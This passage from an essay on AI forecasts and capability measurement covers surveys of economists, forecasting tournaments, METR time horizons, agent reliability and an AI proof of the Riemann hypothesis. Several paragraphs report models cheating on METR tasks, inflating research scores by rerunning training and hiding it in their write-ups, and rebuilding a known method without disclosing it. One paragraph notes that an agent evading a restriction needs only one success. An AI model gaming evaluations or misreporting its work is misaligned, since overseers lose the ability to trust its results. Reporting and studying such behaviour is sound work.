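On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters were the most skeptical, at 45 percent for slow and 13 percent for rapid. The groups' median forecasts of annual economic growth were close together, except for 2050 in the rapid scenario:

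| | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth had averaged 2.4 percent a year over the previous five years. Most economists therefore expect AI to improve greatly but the economy to grow about as fast as before. Even their rapid forecast for 2050 is below the 4.1 percent average from 1951 to 1973, and no group forecast growth near the 30 percent a year that some writers on AI have discussed.

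Economists expect larger changes in work. About 62 percent of American adults have a job or are looking for one. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects that share to be 55 percent in 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. The economists are much less certain about this scenario than the medians suggest, and their combined forecasts imply about a 14 percent chance that the share will be below 45 percent.

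Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption to explain why powerful AI would add so little to growth. They pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity, as Narayanan and Kapoor do in their main argument. Some mentioned shortages of energy and chips, or an aging population.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

Two people may forecast different growth because they expect different AI capabilities, or because they expect the same capabilities to have different effects. To find out which is more common, Karger and colleagues analyzed the variance of the forecasts, the average squared distance from the mean. They pooled the economists' forecasts, which is like picking an economist at random and then picking an outcome from the range that economist considers possible.

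Let *Y* be growth, *R* whether the rapid scenario comes true, and *I* the economist picked. E stands for an average and Var for a variance. The total variance then has four parts:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *R*, *I*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*)] + Var(E[E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*])

In order, they measure:

1. how unsure each economist is about growth once the scenario is known
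2. how much economists disagree about growth in the same scenario
3. how unsure each economist is about which scenario will come true
4. how much economists disagree about which scenario will come true

The last two parts also depend on how much difference the scenario makes to growth.

Suppose Nora forecasts growth of 4.4 percent and Paul forecasts 2.8 percent. At least two sets of beliefs could lead them there:

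| | They disagree about AI | They disagree about its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI | Nora 60%, Paul 20% | Both 40% |
| Growth if AI is rapid | Both 6% | Nora 8%, Paul 4% |
| Growth if it is not | Both 2% | Both 2% |
| Overall forecast | Nora 4.4%, Paul 2.8% | Nora 4.4%, Paul 2.8% |
| 1. Uncertainty about growth | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2. Disagreement about growth | 0 | 1.60 |
| 3. Uncertainty about the scenario | 3.20 | 3.84 |
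| 4. Disagreement about the scenario | 0.64 | 0 |
| Total variance | 4.84 | 6.44 |

The first part is 1 in both columns because the example gives each person a standard deviation of one percentage point in every scenario. In the left column, rapid AI adds 4 points to growth, and each person's probability is 0.2 away from the group average of 0.4. Squaring both numbers and multiplying them gives 16 × 0.04 = 0.64. In the right column, each person's forecast for rapid AI is 2 points away from the group average of 6 percent. Squaring that difference gives 4, and multiplying by the scenario's 40 percent probability gives 1.6.

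If Nora and Paul agreed on the chance of rapid AI, their forecasts in the left column would become identical. In the right column they already agree on that chance, so it cannot be their crux.

The economists in the survey are much more like the right column:

| Share of the variance in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Adults in the labor force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Uncertainty about the outcome | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
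| 2. Disagreement about the outcome | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| 3. Uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| 4. Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Where economists disagree with one another about growth in 2030, their disagreement about effects is about fifty times as large as their disagreement about the scenario.

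That ratio exaggerates the difference, for two reasons. One is that Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, because they had asked for a range of outcomes only overall and for the rapid scenario. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, their disagreement about how fast AI will progress is counted as a disagreement about its effects. Many economists do disagree about how likely slow progress is, and the middle half of them gave it a probability between 17 and 60 percent. But the median economist expects growth to be only 0.6 percentage points higher in the moderate scenario than in the slow one, so by a rough calculation this disagreement accounts for about 2 of the 16 percent.

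Nora and Paul illustrate the other reason. Their forecasts are equally far apart in both columns, but the disagreement counts for 0.64 in one and 1.6 in the other. The method gives extra weight to disagreements about effects that arise in only one scenario, especially an unlikely one. About two-thirds of the economists' disagreement about growth in 2030 arose in the combined slow and moderate scenario, which they consider likely, so most of their disagreement gets little extra weight. After both corrections, disagreement about effects is still several times as large as disagreement about capability.

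A simpler explanation for the small size of the fourth part is that economists think rapid AI would add only about one percentage point to growth, so their growth forecasts barely change whether they give it a 5 or a 20 percent chance. Those two probabilities would lead to very different forecasts for people who thought rapid AI would transform the economy.

### Cunningham's argument

Tom Cunningham, who works on the economics of AI, came to the opposite conclusion in 2025. Karger and colleagues quote his summary: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He argued that forecasters differ mainly about how fast AI will improve, and less about its current economic impact, how fast it will spread, or how well its services can replace those of people.

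Published estimates give him some support. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), they range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year over the next decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate is near the bottom, assumes that AI will soon be able to do only a modest share of work profitably. The highest estimates come from models in which AI automates both production and research, so that growth leads to more growth. These economists can accept each other's reasoning about growth and still reach different estimates because they assume different AI capabilities.

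The survey may contain too few people with extreme expectations to test Cunningham's claim. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed it, and those from AI companies forecast less growth than some leaders of the industry do. Participants may also have interpreted "rapid" differently. If one imagined AI that barely meets the description and another imagined AI far beyond it, their disagreement about AI would look like a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because participants' written explanations described similar AI. Participants who departed from the scenario usually expected faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robots.

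In a draft essay, *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) writes that after two years of work on the subject, he realized he had never really asked what would happen if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks it might happen and that things would then go "bananas". The survey's rapid scenario covers only "most" tasks. The difference could matter a great deal, because if people still have to do a tenth of the work, that tenth can hold back everything that depends on it. An economist could therefore forecast 3.5 percent growth for the survey's scenario and still agree with Cunningham about what would happen if computers could do everything.

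Both explanations may be correct for different groups. Economists who expect roughly the same AI capabilities disagree about their effects, but their disagreement with people who expect AI to do everything is about what AI will be able to do.

### Economic growth and loss of control

Growth forecasts are a poor measure of how dangerous people think AI is. Karger and colleagues asked each person for a median, a 10th percentile and a 90th percentile. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 5 percent could give the same three numbers as someone who puts it at zero. Growth could also stay at 3 percent while companies hand more and more decisions to agents that nobody can correct.

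The economists' disagreement about adoption matters for safety. Someone who expects hospitals to take 30 years to trust agents with prescriptions has less reason to choose Luis's plan for the medication system over Hanna's. But adoption can be slow across the economy and still be fast in a few dangerous places, which a national growth rate would not show.

In the eight-week debate about AI risk, skeptics and concerned participants also made similar forecasts of AI's abilities but disagreed about what would follow. The debate and this survey involved different people and covered different outcomes, which makes the shared pattern more convincing. But this survey did not include human-centered AI researchers as a group either.

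The survey also offers some evidence that people with similar forecasts can want different policies. The public's forecasts of growth and employment were close to the economists', but 57 percent of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14 percent of economists. The economists expected the guarantee to raise labor force participation more than any of the other five policies in the survey, but its cost, or a view about what governments should do, may have mattered more to them.

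### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

When people disagree about what AI will become, their past forecasts should help show whom to believe. From June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, 169 superforecasters and subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

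The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results that came true:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
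| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. For example, a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

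Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly, which favors such rules.

The experts were also more worried about AI in the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views. Results since then have not settled the disagreement either, because the correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The accuracy scores cover hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so they are a weak test of whether the people who foresaw AI's progress were also more worried.

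The tournament's next answers are due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who already expected rapid progress did much better at forecasting 2025. Epoch AI scored 421 people's answers to a survey by the AI Digest, which had recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. So their expectations are close to those of many AI risk researchers.

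| | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, where experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
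| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on most of the tests and far off on revenue and public concern. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave forecasters a starting figure that was months out of date. Epoch AI estimates that a correct figure would have raised the forecast to at most about $19 billion.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no better at predicting AI test scores than people who expected them later. The two groups may still disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects powerful AI to take decades, largely because he considers test scores a poorer guide to how close it is than Eli Lifland of the *AI 2027* team does. Two people with this disagreement could correctly predict the same scores every year and still differ by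 20 years on when AGI will arrive.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from a wider range of people. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

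Todd includes his own mistakes. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. The AI Digest's respondents had done better with less information, expecting 40 percent a year earlier. Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

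AI seems to have advanced in mathematics much faster than most researchers expected. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

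*AI 2027*, which many readers thought extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts. Todd cites an estimate that progress has been 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. *AI 2027* even underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd chose which forecasts to compare and has long argued that AGI may come soon, so his ranking is less reliable than the tournament's scores. But in the tournament, too, superforecasters expected less of AI than experts did, and both groups expected too little.

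Forecasts of economic effects have held up better. Most forecasters expected no large change in growth or employment by now, and there has been none. Todd also wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". A person could therefore be right about AI's abilities and also right to expect, as Narayanan and Kapoor did, that they would change little at first. Revenue forecasts are an exception, and people also used AI at work somewhat more than expected. By the end of 2025, it assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks, compared with a typical forecast of 4 percent.

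None of these results tests whether people will keep control of AI. Human-centered AI researchers rarely attach dates or probabilities to their expectations, and no one has scored those expectations for accuracy.

### How expectations changed from 2025 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same people every month, so it can see how they respond to news. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, known as LEAP. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In the first surveys, most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were predicting.

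The first survey in 2025 included slow, moderate and rapid scenarios nearly identical to those that Karger and colleagues used. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But it had asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of AI, not how likely each scenario was.

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 30 percent chance. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 percent if it doesn't. Her prediction of the panel's share will then differ from the 30 percent she believes. If she gives an average, she will say 34 percent, because 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 10 = 34. If she gives the most likely result, she will say 10 percent.

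A pseudonymous critic, titotal, helped persuade the institute to correct its report. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, quotes the corrected version, in which the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI is closest to the rapid scenario.

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario requires a lot of progress, such as robots that load dishwashers. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already arrived. But someone who expects much less progress than the slow scenario describes has to give the same answer as someone who expects exactly that much. The question would therefore not distinguish the human-centered writers who expect the least of AI from more moderate skeptics.

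Another question avoids these problems because the institute asked it twice in the same form. Panelists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. In its eighth survey, from April and May 2026, the institute compared the answers of people who had also answered in mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected levels:

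| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters, who had underestimated AI the most, also revised their forecasts the most, and the gap between them and the experts shrank by about half in nine months. But about three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11 percent lowered it by more than one level.

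Experts most often compare AI to electricity, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, and on average they give that level a 35 percent chance. They also give a combined 35 percent to the two levels above it, so a typical expert on the panel can't be classed simply as a believer in normal technology or in a transformation as large as the one in *AI 2027*.

The panel's expectations about AGI are now similar too. The median expert and the median superforecaster both give an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. For this question, AGI meant AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost.

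Panelists also forecast AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system can complete at a given success rate. When the survey began, the best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours at 80 percent success on software tasks. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

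Forecasts of AI's abilities and of its effects on people followed different patterns. The median expert expects AI to handle eight-hour software tasks in 2030, while the median member of the public expects this in 2037. But about two-thirds of each group expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Fifty-eight percent of experts think AI will help people make better difficult decisions, compared with 37 percent of the public.

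## Measurements of what AI systems can do, 2022 to 2026

The panel's eight-hour software tasks come from a measure that METR introduced in 2025, when test scores had become hard to interpret. A rise from 60 to 80 percent on an exam shows that a model has improved, but not how much of anyone's job it could do. METR's measure, results in mathematics, and newer studies of reliability bear on three of the five expectations: how general AI becomes, how long it can work unattended, and whether it outperforms people.

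### From chatbots to agents

Before 2022, companies usually trained a separate AI system for each job, such as translating documents or filtering spam. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. People used a single model to write essays, correct programs and summarize contracts, and GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam although OpenAI had not built it specifically for law. Reasoning models followed in late 2024. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Around the same time, companies began connecting models to web browsers, files and programming tools, which turned chatbots into agents that can fill in forms or write and test software.

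A designer who expected each AI system to serve one purpose was therefore wrong about the models, though less wrong about the products. A hospital's medication adviser and its billing assistant can now run on the same model with different instructions and permissions. Hanna can still interview the nurses who will use the adviser, but an update the model's developer made for programmers could change how the adviser suggests doses.

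A model is also much better at some kinds of work than at others. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects the length of task a model can handle to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. If the difference is two orders of magnitude, a model that can handle ten-hour programming tasks can handle only six-minute tasks of another kind. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though the two models in the title lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

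Risk researchers who expected one system to take on many kinds of work were right about the range of work. But the models Hong tested still fall well short of the system that Shah and colleagues plan for, which would at least match almost all skilled adults.

### How a time horizon works

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For example, if three engineers take one, two and four hours, METR counts it as a two-hour task, because 1 × 2 × 4 = 8 and the cube root of 8 is 2. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

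An AI agent then tries each task six times, and a program scores most of the results. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *t* is how long the task takes people, *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's 80 percent horizon for the same model as 25 minutes. An 80 percent chance means odds of four to one, so (25/137)^k must equal 1/4, which makes *k* about 0.815. The formula then gives the model's chance of success at any length:

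| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The 50 percent is an average over very different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the 80 percent horizon at about a quarter of the 50 percent one, and for GPT-5 the ratio was less than a fifth. By the formula above, GPT-5 would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take a person about half a minute or less. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

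### The trend and how far to trust it

The horizons of leading models have grown from under a minute to about a week of work:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about half a minute |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
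| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because METR has changed its tasks. But every estimate shows fast growth, and the estimated growth rate has risen. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year. In January 2026, after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023, or about sevenfold growth a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

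The figures for the newest models are much less certain than those for GPT-5. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in the January set. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The interval is so wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the set. METR then warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results from a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

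Cheating makes the numbers harder to interpret. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks when METR tested it in June 2026. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

Outside analysts have found that the trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out people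 who tried a task and failed. Including them raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because the times of professionals who succeed understate the difficulty of a task that others fail.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. It is therefore much easier for a model to progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range between GPT-4's release and early 2025, so METR's chart overstates their progress in that period compared with their progress since.

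### Whether a long horizon means unattended work

A work-week horizon describes how hard a task is for a person, not how long an agent can run by itself. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. An agent that is five times as fast would complete a 40-hour task in one working day. A much simpler program could monitor a hospital's refrigerators for years but be unable to do any task that takes a person ten minutes.

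METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a program can usually score the result. The people METR timed had never seen the projects, so METR compares a two-hour horizon to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project would often need less time. METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks whether it passes certain tests.

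Figures from inside AI companies better show how agents handle ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, covers tasks that the company's own researchers gave to agents. In October the agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded about three times as often at monitoring training runs as at writing the code that serves models to users, so an average is a poor guide to any particular job. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it now had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

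The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures discredit METR's chart as a guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates from benchmark scores that the best model in September should have had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the figure he takes from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one from Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares the companies' data with benchmark estimates for the same models, the ratios are still 33 and 41.

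Naam's critics reply that some of the tasks may have been impossible, which would strongly affect the 80 percent horizon. If one task in five has no solution, a perfect agent succeeds only 80 percent of the time, and a slightly imperfect one has no 80 percent horizon. Impossible tasks affect the 46 percent figure less, and it is still far below what a work-week horizon would suggest. Success at OpenAI also seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, from 80 percent at about 12 minutes to 46 percent at two to four hours, so the kind of task probably matters more there than its length.

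### Reliability apart from accuracy

Before leaving an agent alone, a hospital needs to know how it fails as well as how often. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four questions from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people:

- *Consistency:* does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task?
- *Robustness:* does it cope when a tool breaks or someone rephrases the instructions?
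- *Predictability:* does its stated confidence show when it is likely to be wrong?
- *Safety:* how often does it break rules, and how bad are the consequences?

To measure consistency, they run every task five times, find the share of attempts that succeed, *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. Suppose one medication agent handles 80 of 100 kinds of order correctly every time and always fails on the other 20, while a second gets every kind right four times out of five. Both are 80 percent accurate. The first scores 1 for consistency, because each *p* is either 0 or 1, and the second scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. A hospital can give the first agent the 80 kinds of order it handles and keep the rest for people, but it can't divide the work this way with the second, which could get any order wrong.

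Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 problems that require browsing the web and working with files. The other set, from the benchmark τ-bench, has 26 airline customer service cases in which the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on the airline cases and almost none on GAIA. Many models still did worse when someone reworded the instructions, although most recovered well from technical faults. The newest models broke fewer rules, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

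The models became better at estimating how often they are right, but on GAIA they did not become better at identifying which answers are wrong. If an agent reports 90 percent confidence in every order and gets 90 percent of them right, its confidence matches its accuracy, but the pharmacist can't use it to decide which orders to check.

A model that fails a task all five times gets a perfect consistency score for it, so a weak model can look more consistent than a stronger one that sometimes succeeds. This may partly explain why smaller models in the study were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study used only two sets of tasks and one way of connecting each model to its tools. The models predate GPT-6 Astra, so newer ones may be more reliable.

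Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the less people supervise an agent, the more reliable it needs to be. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant if someone catches its mistakes, but unacceptable if nobody checks its work. This finding supports the human-centered preference for keeping a person involved, at least for work like prescribing, and is based on evidence about current systems rather than a claim about what machines can never do.

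Unreliability is less reassuring about the risks that concern AI safety researchers. If an agent has an 80 percent chance of success at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has only a 33 percent chance of succeeding five times in a row but a 99.97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The first figure matters to a hospital that needs every order to be right, but an agent trying to get around a restriction needs to succeed only once. Even a 10 percent chance per attempt would give it a 65 percent chance over ten attempts. An agent can therefore be capable enough to cause harm when unsupervised even if it is too unreliable for a company to use that way.

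Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors also use open-world evaluations, in which agents work on a few long tasks under realistic conditions and people study the results closely. Their test with two unpublished research papers was one. Such evaluations can include vague goals and judgments about quality that a program can't score, but they are slow and expensive, and two research questions are too few to establish a success rate or compare models. METR's large set of short, tidy tasks is better suited to those measurements but less suited to open-ended work, though its newest tasks are a step in that direction. Kapoor called the change welcome, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

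### Mathematics, research and judgment

The clearest evidence that AI can go beyond people comes from mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on November 20, 2026. He had found the proof with the company's model, Claude. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude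 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports computer checks that confirmed it again, along with a later version of only 76,000 lines.

Someone reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish the first version. People can trust the result without reading it all because they can check that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and let the computer check the rest. Like the photographer who sets limits for her agent, Alpöge gave up control of many of the steps but had a dependable test of the result. Shneiderman could still call Claude a supertool, because a mathematician guided its approach. But the scholars Xu cites, who think machines will never fully reproduce higher-order human thinking, would have to explain why a proof that people had failed to find for 167 years does not count against their view.

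Results in one domain are most informative about other domains that share its advantages. In mathematics and much of programming, a computer can check an answer within seconds. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning on millions of attempts, and users can reject bad results with little effort. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. METR's November tests included two tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Hospital work falls between the two. A program can check a dose against a limit at once, but it may take weeks to learn whether the treatment was right for the patient.

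AI research is itself partly checkable, which makes Owen and Bye's test informative. The agents had to match a human invention, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, but no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. However, its version made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

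Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly the same training run many times and keeping the best score. Training runs vary by chance, so this produces an apparent improvement even when the method does nothing. Their working notes show that they recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. In Lean, such a result would have failed the check, but here a person had to find the problem, which uses up some of the time an automated researcher is supposed to save.

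Owen and Bye also tested newer models whose training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding that method without disclosing it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method and gave up after several experiments gave poor results. The models therefore had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out. The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye plan to repeat it with others.

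AI can speed up research without being able to do it alone, so this result is compatible with METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Outsiders can't narrow the range without the evidence that Anthropic redacted. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it is uncertain how far and how fast AI research will be automated, and notes that people still set the research priorities.

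AI systems have therefore outperformed people at some work that computers can check. On famous open problems in mathematics, they did so almost three decades before the median date forecast in the December 2024 survey of AI researchers. The expectation that AI will outperform people at nearly everything still depends on whether progress in checkable work carries over to work that requires judgment, which it has done only partly in METR's and Epoch's tests.

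### What the scores leave open

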